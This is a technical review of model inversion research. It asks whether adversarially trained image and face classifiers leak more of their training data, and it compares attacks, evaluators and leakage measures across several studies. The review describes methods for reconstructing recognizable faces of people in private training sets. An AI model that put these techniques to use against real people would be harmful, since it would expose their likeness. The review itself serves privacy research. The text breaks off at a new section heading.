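Mejia and colleagues trained a VGG16 network and a wide ResNet in the standard way, and a second wide ResNet adversarially, with ten attack steps and a perturbation budget of 10 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale. Unlike VGG16, a ResNet has shortcuts that carry a layer's input past the layer.

The simplest attack was gradient ascent from a gray image. Against VGG16, it produced sharp edges and lines that only faintly suggested the class. Pictures from the standard ResNet were slightly more recognizable, but had fractal repetitions of the class and a checkered texture throughout. The adversarially trained ResNet gave clearer pictures, each focused on a single animal or vehicle.

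For the class "bird", the standard ResNet classified the picture as a bird within 3 steps, while the robust one took 1,136. This count is better evidence about robustness than about privacy. The number of steps depends on how steeply the logit rises and how close the nearest adversarial example lies to a gray image. An attacker can also easily run a thousand steps on such a small picture.

The attack raised the "bird" logit to 150 on the standard ResNet and 44 on the robust one, whereas training images averaged 11 and 7. Mejia and colleagues then gave the standard ResNet the bird reconstructed from the robust one, and its logit was 21, about twice the average for a training image. So the standard network had also learned the visible features of a bird. Gradient ascent didn't produce them because meaningless patterns raised the logit much further.

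The second attack, the DeepDream variant, takes ten gradient steps at each of four image sizes and runs through the whole sequence five times. This steers the search away from fine adversarial patterns and greatly improved the pictures from the standard models, especially VGG16. Those from the standard ResNet still tended to contain several copies of the object or its parts, such as extra wheels on trucks and extra antlers on deer. The robust model's pictures hardly improved, but the attack now worked from random starting images too. Nine such starts gave birds of different colors and shapes, including what looked like an ostrich and a hummingbird.

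For the third attack, Mejia and colleagues trained an image generator, using CIFAR-10's validation images as the attacker's public data. Part of the generator's loss rewarded images that the target classifier assigned to the right class. When the target was a standard classifier, the generator soon learned to fool it with a little added noise while making the rest of the picture realistic enough to pass the discriminator. The results therefore reflected the validation images more than the training data. This can happen with any generator-based attack, because a realistic picture may come entirely from the attacker's own images.

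### What stayed hidden

Even with the robust model, the attacks recovered a background only when most of a class's photographs shared it. Planes appeared against blue sky, boats on water, trucks on roads, and deer and horses on grass or open fields. Dogs appear in many settings in CIFAR-10, and their reconstructions had little behind them but contrasting color. Advertisements on trucks and logos on planes showed up as blurred, unreadable lines.

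Mejia and colleagues saw the same selectivity when they started the attack from a training photograph of a cat. The standard ResNet's gradient filled the picture with extra cats and destroyed the original shapes. The robust model's gradient exaggerated the cat's typical features and began to blur a person's foot and trousers in the background. Details that don't help identify the class seem relatively safe from this kind of attack, but in a face classifier the face is what identifies the class.

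### Scores and training differences

Mejia and colleagues used the attacked model's features to score each reconstruction against its nearest training image. The table gives each model's average score and accuracy.

| | Standard VGG16 | Standard wide ResNet | Adversarially trained wide ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training epochs (passes through the data) | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Training accuracy | 99.2% | 95.7% | 99.7% |
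| Validation accuracy | 82.2% | 84.9% | 78.5% |
| Feature similarity to nearest training image | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| Pixel distance to that image | 132.5 | 97.1 | 82.4 |

The robust model leaked the most by pixel distance. The models rank differently by feature similarity, where VGG16 had an almost perfect score of 0.99 despite having the worst pixel distance. Mejia and colleagues concluded that VGG16's features do not distinguish between members of the same class.

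Torp and colleagues credit this experiment with making previously intractable low-resolution attacks succeed, and Smith and colleagues call their own later result for adversarial training surprising in light of it. The comparison is small for such an influential finding, with only one adversarially trained model. The two standard models differ by 35.4 in pixel distance, while the two ResNets, one standard and one adversarially trained, differ by only 14.7. On this measure, the choice of architecture mattered more than adversarial training. Without repeated training runs, it is unclear how much the distances vary by chance.

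The two ResNets differ in more than adversarial training. The robust one trained for twice as long, with an initial learning rate ten times higher. The gap between its training and validation accuracy was 21 percentage points, compared with 11 for the standard ResNet, so it had overfitted more. An overfitted model may retain more about its training images, which could bring its reconstructions closer to them whether or not it was robust.

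The longer schedule may not fully explain the gap. *Trade-offs between membership privacy & adversarially robust learning* (2020) cites earlier work in which adversarial training almost always made overfitting worse, although its own proofs for a simple setting show that the privacy risk can rise or fall. If adversarial training caused the gap, overfitting would be one way robustness leads to leakage rather than a rival explanation. VGG16 had a gap of 17 points and the largest pixel distance, which is a reason to doubt that overfitting explains everything.

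Mejia and colleagues also scored the robust ResNet after only ten epochs. Across the four measurements, pixel distance fell as robustness rose. But robustness and training time increased together in that run, so the extra measurement can't separate their effects. A standard ResNet trained for 200 epochs on the same schedule would have been more useful.

The search for the nearest training image has its own problem, because it relies on the features of the model under attack. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) took pairs of unrelated photographs and adjusted one until a standard network's features for the two were nearly identical, yet the adjusted photograph looked almost the same as before. *On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space* (2026) reports a similar effect in CLIP, a network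 that maps images and captions into a shared feature space. An image's features changed greatly while the image looked almost the same.

A search in a standard model's features can therefore pick a training image that looks nothing like the reconstruction. The pixel distance to that image is at least as large as the distance to the closest one, and usually larger. This error probably inflates the standard models' distances more than the robust model's, which would exaggerate the difference between them. Using one independent network to find the neighbors for all three models would have been fairer.

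### Class likeness or copied photograph

The pixel distances also can't show how close any reconstruction came to a real photograph, because Mejia and colleagues don't state the scale of the pixel values. If the values ran from 0 to 1, two images with 3,072 values each could be at most √3072, or about 55, apart, so a distance of 82.4 would be impossible. If they ran from 0 to 255, that distance would mean a typical difference of 1.5 brightness steps per value, and the reconstructions would be almost exact copies.

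Judging by the logits, the reconstructions are unlikely to be near-exact copies of training images. A robust classifier should give similar logits to a photograph and a near-copy of it, but the reconstructed bird's logit reached 44, while training images averaged 7. The attack keeps raising the logit long after the picture is recognizable, and nothing stops it at a real photograph, so it tends to produce something closer to a caricature of the class.

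Some evidence suggests that the robust model leaked more than the look of a generic bird. The training images nearest to its reconstruction all showed the same type of bird, with the same blue neck and black body. The nearest images for the standard models' reconstructions varied widely in pose, species and background. The attack may have recovered the look of one subgroup within the class. But the robust model's features may just group birds by color, in which case any picture of a blue-necked bird would have had the same nearest images.

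Comparing the reconstructions with photographs the model never trained on would help determine whether they reveal specific training images. If a reconstruction is as close to a held-out bird as to its nearest training bird, it shows what birds in CIFAR-10 look like, but not which photographs were in the training set. Mejia and colleagues don't make this comparison, and they concede in their conclusion that separating a specific training sample from trends in the dataset needs more work.

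### Feature inversion with robust ImageNet classifiers

Engstrom and colleagues provide better-controlled evidence for one part of the argument. They trained a standard and a robust ResNet-50 on a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, such as dog and bird. They trained both for 110 epochs with the same learning rates and batch size. On ordinary images, the standard network scored 98.0 percent and the robust one 92.4 percent. Under attacks of total length 3, the standard network scored 4.7 percent and the robust one 81.9 percent.

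The experiment inverted features instead of classes, with the feature-matching procedure that Ilyas and colleagues used to build their training sets. Again, only the robust network produced pictures that resembled the target, whether the search started from another photograph or from noise. Because the training schedules were matched, longer training cannot explain the difference.

They also limited how far the pixels could move. In the standard network, a small change to the starting image brought its features close to the target's, but in the robust network this did not happen until the limit was far larger than the perturbations used in training. Rojas-Gomez, Yeh and colleagues (2021), in *Inverting Adversarially Robust Networks for Image Synthesis*, reached a similar conclusion by training a simple decoder to turn features back into images. The decoder reconstructed images better from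 robust features than from standard ones.

These reconstructions don't require the network to have memorized its training data. Engstrom and colleagues' targets came from the test set, and the inversion also worked for ImageNet classes outside the training data and for structured random patterns. Robust features retain the visible content of any input image. That would matter to a company that stores feature vectors assuming they can't be turned back into photographs, but an attacker who has only the weights has no such vectors to invert.

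### Image synthesis from class scores

*Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019), a companion paper by the same team, came closer to model inversion. It generated pictures of a chosen class by following a robust classifier's gradient for 60 steps, with no image generator. The pictures measured 224 by 224 pixels and covered all 1,000 ImageNet classes, although the classifier was only 45 percent accurate.

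The Inception Score, computed here on 50,000 pictures, is high when a separate classifier confidently recognizes each picture and the set covers many classes. On ImageNet, the robust classifier's pictures scored 259.0, above the 233.1 of BigGAN, a leading generator at the time. Real ImageNet photographs scored 331.9. On CIFAR-10, the robust classifier's pictures scored 7.5, below BigGAN's 9.2.

The ImageNet result reversed under a second measure, the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real pictures in a network's feature space. Lower is better, and the robust classifier scored 36.0 to BigGAN's 7.4. Santurkar and colleagues explain that their pictures are essentially adversarial examples, which often fool other classifiers too, so a score based on another classifier's confidence is too high. The same weakness could affect any attack accuracy computed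 with a single evaluator.

Both scores describe a whole collection of pictures, so neither measures a loss of privacy. Santurkar and colleagues didn't compare their results with individual training photographs. They also helped the search, as Kaur and colleagues did, by fitting its starting points to real images of the class. Even a perfect picture of a goldfish exposes no particular photograph, and the same is true of CIFAR-10's generic bird.

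Two of their other experiments show that a convincing picture can mislead. In one, they blanked out part of a photograph and used the classifier's gradient to fill it in. Some of the failed results looked plausible but didn't match the original. In the other, they trained a classifier to tell horses from zebras and used it to turn images of one into the other. One version had apparently learned to associate horses with blue sky, so the attempt to make a horse failed. Following the gradient shows what a classifier associates with a class, which may not be the object the class is named after.

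More recent work has made such pictures much better by adding training for that purpose. In *Joint Discriminative-Generative Modeling via Dual Adversarial Training*, Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) start with a robust classifier and add a second loss. They run gradient ascent from unrelated images to produce fake pictures, then train the network to tell these from real data. On ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels, their largest model matched the image quality of VAR-d16, a dedicated generator, and beat two diffusion models. This shows how much a classifier can learn about the appearance of its data while staying robust, but not how much ordinary adversarial training exposes, because the second loss explicitly teaches the network to generate.

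### Inverting CLIP without a generator

Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, repeated feature inversion on CLIP and on DINO, a network that learns image features without captions. They made robust versions of both by adversarially fine-tuning existing models on ImageNet. Each inversion started from a slightly noisy gray image and ran 500 gradient steps to match the features of a target photograph. Inverting standard CLIP produced noise, while inverting robust CLIP recovered the subject, colors, layout and small details such as text from a feature vector of just 640 numbers.

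They then evaluated each network's reconstructions using the other networks, which Mejia and colleagues had not done. The table gives the average feature similarity between 100 photographs and their reconstructions, where 1 is a perfect match. The robust models here are the versions fine-tuned without class labels.

| Reconstructed from | Judged by standard CLIP | Judged by robust CLIP | Judged by standard DINO | Judged by robust DINO |
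|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CLIP | 0.99 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Robust CLIP | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| Standard DINO | 0.26 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.31 |
| Robust DINO | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 1.00 |

Every network's reconstructions scored almost perfectly on that same network, including the ones that look like noise to a person, so the attacked model's own score is a poor measure of the attack's success. Only the other networks' scores separate good reconstructions from bad. On standard DINO, standard CLIP's reconstructions scored 0.07 and robust CLIP's scored 0.43. Robust DINO's reconstructions likewise scored higher than standard DINO's on standard CLIP. These results strongly support the claim that robust features are easier to invert.

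In another experiment, Croce and colleagues supplied only a text prompt and searched for an image whose features matched it. This is closer to model inversion, because the attacker has no features from a real photograph. The search on robust CLIP produced recognizable features of public figures and famous paintings, while the same search on standard CLIP produced mostly noise. Croce and colleagues say CLIP memorized these subjects during its original training. They judged the images by eye and chose famous subjects, so the experiment doesn't show that the same search would expose a private person who appears in only a few photographs.

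Croce and colleagues made CLIP robust by adversarially fine-tuning it for two passes through ImageNet after its standard training, so the likenesses probably came from the standard model, and fine-tuning made them easier to extract. Standard CLIP also produced interpretable images when they changed the attack to optimize 32 randomly altered views of each picture at once, although robust CLIP's images were still better and had much less fine-grained noise. *CLIPAG* (2023) had already combined a robust CLIP with multiple views to generate images without a generator, but *Text-to-Image Generation Via Energy-Based CLIP* (2024) notes that CLIPAG's results were often unrealistic and relied heavily on the multiple views.

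Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, went further with standard CLIP models. They write the picture as a sum of layers at resolutions from 1 by 1 to 224 by 224, and optimize them all at once while randomly shifting the picture and adding noise. Optimizing the pixels directly gave the familiar noisy images. Random shifts, added noise and an ensemble of three models gave some structure, and using the layers as well produced coherent images of volcanoes and city streets after 100 steps. The method also recovered much of a photograph's content and style from a vector of 512 numbers. D’Orazio, Briglia and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Inversion Turns CLIP into a Decoder*, also generate images from an unmodified CLIP by working from coarse to fine, but they use an adversarially robust initialization.

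These results suggest that part of the difference Mejia and colleagues saw arose because their simplest attack was weak. Their DeepDream results also suggest this, since a coarse-to-fine search helped most against the standard models. A standard model that yields only noise under plain gradient ascent may still hold recognizable information that a better search can extract.

But better searches make the source of that information harder to identify. Engstrom and colleagues warn that building assumptions about natural images into the optimization makes it difficult to tell what came from the model and what came from the assumptions. Fort and Whitaker judged their pictures mostly by eye, and found that some CLIP models were very poor generators for no obvious reason.

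## Generator-based attacks on adversarially trained face classifiers

One way to isolate a classifier's contribution to a reconstruction is to attack every classifier with the same image generator. Smith and colleagues did this with face classifiers, in which each class is one person, so a successful reconstruction shows what that person looks like.

### Matched face classifiers

Smith and colleagues compared standard and adversarially trained versions of ResNet-152 and DenseNet-169 on FaceScrub and on the 1,000-person subset of CelebA. For each network and dataset, they attacked one standard classifier and two classifiers adversarially trained with ten attack steps. The two training budgets were 0.01 and 0.031 on FaceScrub (about 2.5 and 8 brightness steps out of 255) and 0.0025 and 0.01 on CelebA.

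The classifiers all start from weights pretrained on ImageNet and train for 100 epochs with the same optimizer and initial learning rate. This removes the difference in training time that complicates Mejia and colleagues' comparison. The robust classifiers still lose some accuracy, and less accurate classifiers tend to leak less, so a fall in leakage could come from the lost accuracy rather than from any change in the features.

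Adversarial training made the classifiers robust at a small test budget but not at a much larger one. For ResNet-152 on FaceScrub, robust accuracy at a test budget of 0.0025 was 5.4 percent for the standard classifier, 89.1 percent after adversarial training with the smaller budget, and 84.8 percent after training with the larger one. At a test budget of 0.031, even the classifier trained with that budget reached only 12.8 percent.

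### Opposite rankings under two evaluators

Smith and colleagues ran the Plug-and-Play Attack on 100 people from each dataset. They scored every reconstruction with both the usual and the robust evaluator. The table gives the results for ResNet-152 on FaceScrub.

| Target classifier | Accuracy on real photographs | Attack accuracy, usual evaluator | Attack accuracy, robust evaluator | Face-embedding distance (lower = more leakage) |
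|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.3% | 82.3% | 46.3% | 0.806 |
| Adversarially trained, ε = 0.01 | 92.8% | 67.6% | 93.4% | 0.758 |
| Adversarially trained, ε = 0.031 | 89.1% | 43.0% | 90.1% | 0.849 |

Adversarial training with the larger budget cuts leakage almost in half under the usual evaluator but nearly doubles it under the robust one. Both columns describe the same saved images, so the attack can't explain the difference. Counting the evaluator's top five predictions doesn't remove the conflict. The standard classifier then scores 96.1 percent under the usual evaluator and 76.1 percent under the robust one, while the ε = 0.031 classifier scores 71.5 and 98.2 percent.

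By face-embedding distance, the classifier trained at 0.01 leaks more than the standard one and the classifier trained at 0.031 leaks less, which doesn't match either evaluator's results.

No column in the table gives evidence that adversarial training protects privacy. Even the lowest attack accuracy, 43.0 percent, is more than 200 times the accuracy of random guessing.

Smith and colleagues also tested a link that was missing from the theory, and found that adversarial training does turn a classifier's gradients toward directions that the attacker's generator can follow. During the attack, the average alignment score was 0.144 for the standard classifier, against 0.420 and 0.393 for the two robust ones. The other three combinations of design and dataset show a similar jump, to between 0.41 and 0.51. In heatmaps, the robust classifiers' gradients traced the eyes, nose, mouth and outline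 of the face. The attacker therefore gets a more usable gradient from a robust classifier, but whether this leads to a better likeness is disputed.

### CelebA, DenseNet-169 and a second attack

Smith and colleagues also attacked the ResNet-152 classifiers for FaceScrub with IF-GMI, which adjusts StyleGAN2's internal features as well as its latent code, so the search can produce a wider range of images. Each cell in the table lists the result for the standard classifier first, then the results for the classifiers trained with the smaller and the larger budget.

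| Setting | Usual evaluator | Robust evaluator | Face-embedding distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, ResNet-152, Plug-and-Play | 45.9 / 41.5 / 26.6% | 51.8 / 71.3 / 73.4% | 0.852 / 0.822 / 0.887 |
| FaceScrub, DenseNet-169, Plug-and-Play | 89.0 / 73.7 / 46.5% | 64.1 / 95.9 / 91.9% | 0.763 / 0.734 / 0.839 |
| FaceScrub, ResNet-152, IF-GMI | 97.6 / 89.9 / 67.7% | 75.4 / 98.6 / 97.5% | 0.724 / 0.730 / 0.788 |

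In every row, leakage falls as the training budget grows when measured with the usual evaluator, but both robust classifiers leak more than the standard one when measured with the robust evaluator. On CelebA, that gap is only about 20 percentage points.

Measured by distance, the classifier trained with the smaller budget leaks the most under the Plug-and-Play Attack in all three settings, and the one trained with the larger budget leaks the least. This would fit Srinivas and colleagues' finding that gradients are most recognizable at an intermediate level of robustness. It would also fit a simpler explanation, that heavy adversarial training reduces accuracy and this in turn reduces leakage. However, the differences are a few hundredths between single trained models, and under IF-GMI the standard classifier leaks slightly more than the other two.

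### A changed loss and a larger step

A low score can also mean that the attack searched badly. To check this, Smith and colleagues made two changes to the Plug-and-Play Attack, which they designed mainly to test privacy defenses. They raised the initial learning rate from 0.005 to 0.05 and replaced the Poincaré distance with cross-entropy, with or without negative label smoothing.

Negative label smoothing sets the target score slightly above 1 for the chosen person and slightly below 0 for everyone else. With a smoothing value of −0.05 and 530 people, the chosen person's target is about 1.05. At a score of 0.99, the gradient on that person's logit then has a magnitude of 0.06, compared with 0.01 for a target of 1. The gradient never reaches zero because no score can reach 1.05.

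The table compares the original attack with the smoothed version on ResNet-152.

| Dataset and measure | Standard | Smaller budget | Larger budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaceScrub, usual evaluator | 82.3 → 96.9% | 67.6 → 84.2% | 43.0 → 63.2% |
| FaceScrub, robust evaluator | 46.3 → 76.4% | 93.4 → 96.5% | 90.1 → 94.2% |
| FaceScrub, face-embedding distance | 0.806 → 0.712 | 0.758 → 0.766 | 0.849 → 0.829 |
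| CelebA, usual evaluator | 45.9 → 69.5% | 41.5 → 56.9% | 26.6 → 36.4% |
| CelebA, robust evaluator | 51.8 → 66.2% | 71.3 → 67.1% | 73.4 → 70.3% |
| CelebA, face-embedding distance | 0.852 → 0.838 | 0.822 → 0.863 | 0.887 → 0.911 |

Under the usual evaluator, measured leakage rises for all three classifiers and their order stays the same. Under the robust evaluator, the standard classifier still leaks less than the classifier trained with the smaller budget, but the gap shrinks from 47 points to 20 on FaceScrub and from about 20 points to 1 on CelebA. Much of the robust classifiers' apparent excess leakage therefore came from the original attack's weakness against the standard classifier. In the pixel searches on CLIP, too, a better search helped most where the gradient was noisiest.

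By face-embedding distance, the improved attack reverses the FaceScrub result. The standard classifier now leaks the most, at 0.712.

On CelebA, even whether the attack improved depends on the measure. Against the classifier trained with the smaller budget, the new version scores 15 points higher than the old one under the usual evaluator but 4 points lower under the robust one, and its faces are farther from the person's real photographs. An attacker who tuned the method using only the usual evaluator would keep a change that may have made the likenesses worse.

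DenseNet-169 on CelebA is the one clear exception to the robust evaluator's ranking. Under the smoothed attack, the robust evaluator identifies 75.9 percent of the reconstructions from the standard classifier, 87.9 percent from the classifier trained with the smaller budget, and 70.0 percent from the one trained with the larger budget. The larger-budget classifier is also much less accurate on real photographs than the standard one, at 70.1 percent against 85.6 percent.

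The changes don't improve every attack. They lowered IF-GMI's scores from the usual evaluator for all three classifiers. With the smoothed version, the score fell from 97.6 to 90.8 percent for the standard classifier, and from 89.9 to 77.9 percent and from 67.7 to 56.3 percent for the two robust ones. Plain cross-entropy lowered the scores further. Smith and colleagues suggest other learning rates might work better there. They always changed the loss and the learning rate together in these tests, so the results don't show how much each contributed.

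### Why the evaluators disagree

Smith and colleagues' explanation builds on Torp and colleagues' account of non-robust features. An attack on a standard classifier can add faint patterns to the generated face, and an evaluator that relies on similar patterns will then identify the person even if a human viewer would not. The opposite error is also possible, because an attack on a robust classifier may recover visible facial structure that the usual evaluator gives little weight.

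In the 101-pixel example, suppose an attacker inverts the standard and the robust classifier, changing a blank image by the same total length each time. With its weights scaled to length 1, each classifier gives its own reconstruction a score of 1 and the other classifier's reconstruction a score of 1/√5, or about 0.45. As evaluators, the two classifiers therefore rank the reconstructions in opposite orders, even though both sets of scores are correct.

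In the same example, a generator that could draw only the visible pixel would make the two reconstructions identical, so every evaluator would score them the same. StyleGAN2 is evidently less restrictive, and some differences between the two kinds of classifier remain in its images, whether as faint patterns or as different choices of visible features.

The usual evaluator correctly identifies 96.9 percent of FaceScrub's test photographs and 91.2 percent of CelebA's, while the robust evaluator identifies 93.3 and 83.4 percent. The robust evaluator's high scores for robust classifiers therefore can't come from being better at recognizing these people in general, but accuracy on natural images doesn't establish which evaluator to believe.

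Some of the scores are suspiciously high, exceeding those for real photographs. The robust evaluator identifies 98.6 percent of the IF-GMI reconstructions from the ε = 0.01 classifier, compared with 93.3 percent of real photographs. The usual evaluator identifies 97.6 percent of the reconstructions from the standard classifier, compared with 96.9 percent of real photographs. Generated portraits may be cleaner than FaceScrub's pictures. An attack that keeps raising a score may also exaggerate features that the target and the evaluator share, as the pixel attacks did with birds.

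Shared features explain only part of the effect of changing evaluators. If they were the only cause, a standard classifier's reconstructions would score lower with the robust evaluator than with the usual one. This happens on FaceScrub, but on CelebA the scores rise from 45.9 to 51.8 percent with ResNet-152 and from 50.3 to 68.1 percent with DenseNet-169. The robust classifiers' scores rise more, which is consistent with the shared-features explanation, but something else about the CelebA evaluators also affects the scores.

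Smith and colleagues say they treat neither evaluator as ground truth, yet they conclude that the usual score understates leakage from classifiers that rely on robust features. That conclusion holds only if the robust evaluator is closer to the truth for those classifiers. The numbers alone are equally consistent with the robust evaluator overstating leakage.

### Checks against human judgment

Results from a third evaluator suggest that the usual one overstates attack accuracy on standard classifiers. *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation* (Ho, Koh and colleagues, 2025) replaced the usual evaluator with Gemini 2.0, a general-purpose model that takes both images and text, and asked it whether a reconstruction and four real photographs of the target all showed the same person. For the Plug-and-Play Attack on a ResNet-152 trained on FaceScrub, attack accuracy was 86.8 percent with the usual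 evaluator and 30.3 percent with Gemini.

The two methods hardly agreed on individual reconstructions. The usual evaluator accepted 90.9 percent of those that Gemini accepted and 85.1 percent of those that Gemini rejected.

Ho and colleagues explain the false matches as an unusual kind of adversarial example, an image that the model assigns to the target person although it doesn't look like that person. Adversarial examples often transfer between networks trained for the same task on the same data, as the attacked model and the usual evaluator are.

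To test this, they collected reconstructions from a ResNet-18 that their reference judgment had rejected. The usual evaluator still matched 89.0 percent of them to the target. As a control, they assigned the same number of ordinary public portraits to random FaceScrub identities, and the evaluator matched only 0.9 percent. So the evaluator fails on faces optimized against a similar network, not on faces in general.

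Because Gemini also makes mistakes, Ho and colleagues compared both evaluators with human judgment. Four raters looked at each of 300 reconstructions from ten attack setups, and the researchers kept the 215 on which at least three raters agreed. Against these human labels, the usual evaluator had a false-positive rate of 43.7 percent. Gemini's rate was 15.1 percent in that comparison and 22.9 percent in another. The usual evaluator's rate is still high, but it is about half the rate measured against Gemini, perhaps because the mix of attacks was different and the cases that were unclear to raters had been removed.

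None of the classifiers that Ho and colleagues list had undergone adversarial training. Their results make it likely that the 82.3 percent for the standard classifier is much too high, and the robust evaluator's 46.3 percent supports this. No one has tested whether the robust evaluator's 93.4 percent for a robust classifier is also too high. The evaluator and that classifier learned the same task from the same photographs, with the same kind of adversarial training, so false matches could transfer to the evaluator too. However, robust networks are hard to fool with faint patterns, and Croce and colleagues found that robust versions of CLIP can be better measures of how similar two images look to people. Still, images can look similar without showing the same person, as with two men who have the same beard and haircut.

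Struppek and colleagues compare the attacker to a sketch artist who draws faces from what the model has learned. A sketch succeeds if someone who sees it can pick out the right person, and human studies of reconstructed faces have come close to testing this. In *Prediction Exposes Your Face* (2024), 20 participants saw five real photographs of each of 50 people, along with two reconstructions, and chose the reconstruction that matched better. Participants chose the one from the paper's own attack 74.4 percent of the time. This result ranks two attacks on one classifier, and participants had to choose a reconstruction even if neither looked like the person.

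*Assessing Privacy Risks from Feature Vector Reconstruction Attacks* (2022) used a more suitable design, but to study a different attack, which rebuilds a face from a stored feature vector. Its 200 participants saw a reconstruction alongside the five closest candidates from an automatic search, then said which candidate, if any, was the same person and how confident they were.

The same design would suit standard and robust classifiers. Participants would see unlabeled reconstructions of the same people from both kinds, mixed together, and try to pick each person out of a lineup that includes similar-looking strangers. The study would measure how often participants identify the right person and show which evaluator's errors are larger for each kind of classifier. It would need strong attacks on both, since a weak attack would put the standard classifier's reconstructions at a disadvantage.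 The result would also depend on whether participants knew the people in the photographs, because people are poor judges of small differences in unfamiliar faces.

### A black-box attack on a robust digit classifier

The Plug-and-Play Attack and IF-GMI both use the target's gradients. *Boosting Model Inversion Attacks with Adversarial Examples* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) studies an attacker who sees only the scores a classifier returns. The attacker trains a second network, the inversion model, to turn a list of scores back into the picture that produced it. The attacker also fools the target with adversarial examples and adds them to the inversion model's training data. From these examples, the inversion model learns which parts of a picture determine the class.

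Zhou and colleagues also tested face classifiers, but their adversarially trained target classified handwritten digits from MNIST. It learned the digits 0 to 4 from private images, and the attacker had only images of 5 to 9.

Adversarial training reduced or increased leakage depending on the perturbation bound used in training. With a bound of 0.02, it reduced the accuracy of both the newer attack and an older one, and reconstructed 1s looked like 7s. With a bound of 0.3, leakage increased, and reconstructed 2s looked more like the originals than those from the standard classifier did. An ordinary classifier correctly labeled 83.9 percent of the older attack's reconstructions at 0.02 and 93.2 percent at 0.3. Both targets were 99.7 percent accurate on clean images, so lost accuracy can't explain the difference in leakage between them.

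The choice of evaluator also matters here, though much less. At 0.02, Zhou and colleagues' own attack scored 93.5 percent with an adversarially trained evaluator and 97.7 percent with the ordinary one. At 0.3, the adversarially trained evaluator gave the higher score, 99.6 percent against 98.1 percent.

Zhou and colleagues study an attacker that trains a stand-in for the target on the target's answers to queries. They suggest that a robust classifier is easier to imitate because it overfits less and responds less to noise, and that a better imitation yields a better inversion model. This mechanism has little to do with recognizable gradients. They don't test it, and the claim about overfitting conflicts with the earlier work in which adversarial training usually made overfitting worse.

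The result is hard to apply to faces, partly because a reconstructed digit does not expose anyone. A budget of 0.3 is also nearly ten times the largest that Smith and colleagues used, and MNIST digits tolerate it only because they are almost purely black and white. Zhou and colleagues made their training examples with the one-step attack, which can leave a network vulnerable to multi-step attacks when the budget is large, so the classifier trained at 0.3 may be less robust than one would expect from that budget.

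### The 2019 claim after these attacks

A measured reconstruction rate is only a lower bound, so the fairest test of Mejia and colleagues' claim uses the strongest attack on each classifier. The following results are for ResNet-152 on FaceScrub, across both attacks and their variants.

| Measure | Standard | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual evaluator | 97.6% | 89.9% | 67.7% |
| Robust evaluator | 76.4% | 98.6% | 97.5% |
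| Face-embedding distance | 0.712 | 0.730 | 0.788 |

The claim holds under the robust evaluator but fails on the other two measures. On CelebA, face-embedding distance supports the claim for the smaller budget and contradicts it for the larger one. The usual evaluator's result against the claim should carry less weight because Ho and colleagues found many false matches. The distances are harder to dismiss because FaceNet produces them without ranking the people in the private dataset against one another.

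In the 2019 pixel searches, the robust classifier had a large advantage because following its gradient alone could produce a recognizable animal. A face generator makes the attacker's images realistic regardless of the target. With a generator, the robust classifier's advantage is smaller and shrinks further as the attack improves, which the analysis of generator-based gradients suggested would happen.

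An adversarially trained face classifier gives an attacker gradients that follow the face more closely than a standard classifier's do, and reconstructions that other robust networks identify almost every time. No experiment has yet established that people would recognize these reconstructions more often than those from an equally strong attack on a standard classifier.

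## Statistical comparisons: does robustness predict leakage?

Comparing a standard classifier with a few adversarially trained ones shows the effect of one training method. A broader test is to compare many classifiers trained in different ways and check whether the more robust ones leak more. Torp and colleagues ran this test on classifiers trained to resist model inversion. The privacy defenses they chose weren't designed to change robustness, so any link between robustness and leakage would be a side effect.

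### A regression on 18 classifiers

The test covered three defenses, all meant to limit how much information about the private photographs ends up in the model.

- MID (Mutual Information Defense) penalizes an estimate of how much the network's internal features reveal about the input.
- BiDO (Bilateral Dependency Optimization) penalizes statistical dependence between the input and the internal features, and rewards dependence between those features and the output.
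- TL-DMI (Transfer Learning Defense against Model Inversion) starts from a network trained on public images and fine-tunes only its later layers on the private photographs.

Torp and colleagues tested 18 classifiers. Sixteen were an undefended version and three defended versions of ResNet-152 and ResNet-18, each trained on both FaceScrub and CelebA. The other two were TL-DMI models on CelebA with one fewer layer frozen. The researchers ran the Plug-and-Play Attack on each classifier and measured its robust accuracy with AutoAttack on 1,024 photographs.

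At the usual budget of 0.031, robust accuracy was exactly zero for 16 of the 18 models and 0.3 and 0.4 percent for the other two, so the regression uses robust accuracy at budgets of 0.0025, 0.0005 and 0.00001. The table gives the results for ResNet-152 on FaceScrub.

| Classifier | Attack accuracy | Clean accuracy | Robust, ε = 0.0025 | Robust, ε = 0.0005 | Robust, ε = 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
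| Undefended | 88.2% | 95.8% | 12.2% | 89.9% | 96.0% |
| BiDO | 78.0% | 92.8% | 12.1% | 84.7% | 92.3% |
| MID | 39.1% | 95.0% | 0.6% | 77.0% | 92.8% |
| TL-DMI | 19.0% | 91.1% | 0% | 0% | 86.7% |

Clean accuracy, meaning accuracy on ordinary photographs, doesn't explain this pattern, because MID is more accurate than BiDO but leaks half as much. The four models rank in the same order by robust accuracy, at both 0.0025 and 0.0005, as they do by leakage.

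To test the pattern across all 18 models, Torp and colleagues fitted a beta regression, a method for outcomes that lie between 0 and 1. It predicts the log-odds of the expected attack accuracy μ:

ln( μ / (1 − μ) ) = β₀ + β₁A + β₂R₀.₀₀₂₅ + β₃R₀.₀₀₀₅ + β₄R₀.₀₀₀₀₁

A is clean accuracy, and each R is robust accuracy at the budget in its subscript. The fit was very close, with a pseudo-R² of 0.952 (here, the squared correlation between predicted and measured leakage on the log-odds scale). Predictions differed from measured attack accuracy by 4.2 percentage points on average. An ordinary linear regression did almost as well, with an adjusted R² of 0.934.

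Clean accuracy alone gave a pseudo-R² of 0.485, and letting its effect differ between the two datasets raised this to 0.574. Robust accuracy at 0.0005 alone gave 0.733. The three robust accuracies together, without clean accuracy, gave 0.952.

### The robustness cost of privacy

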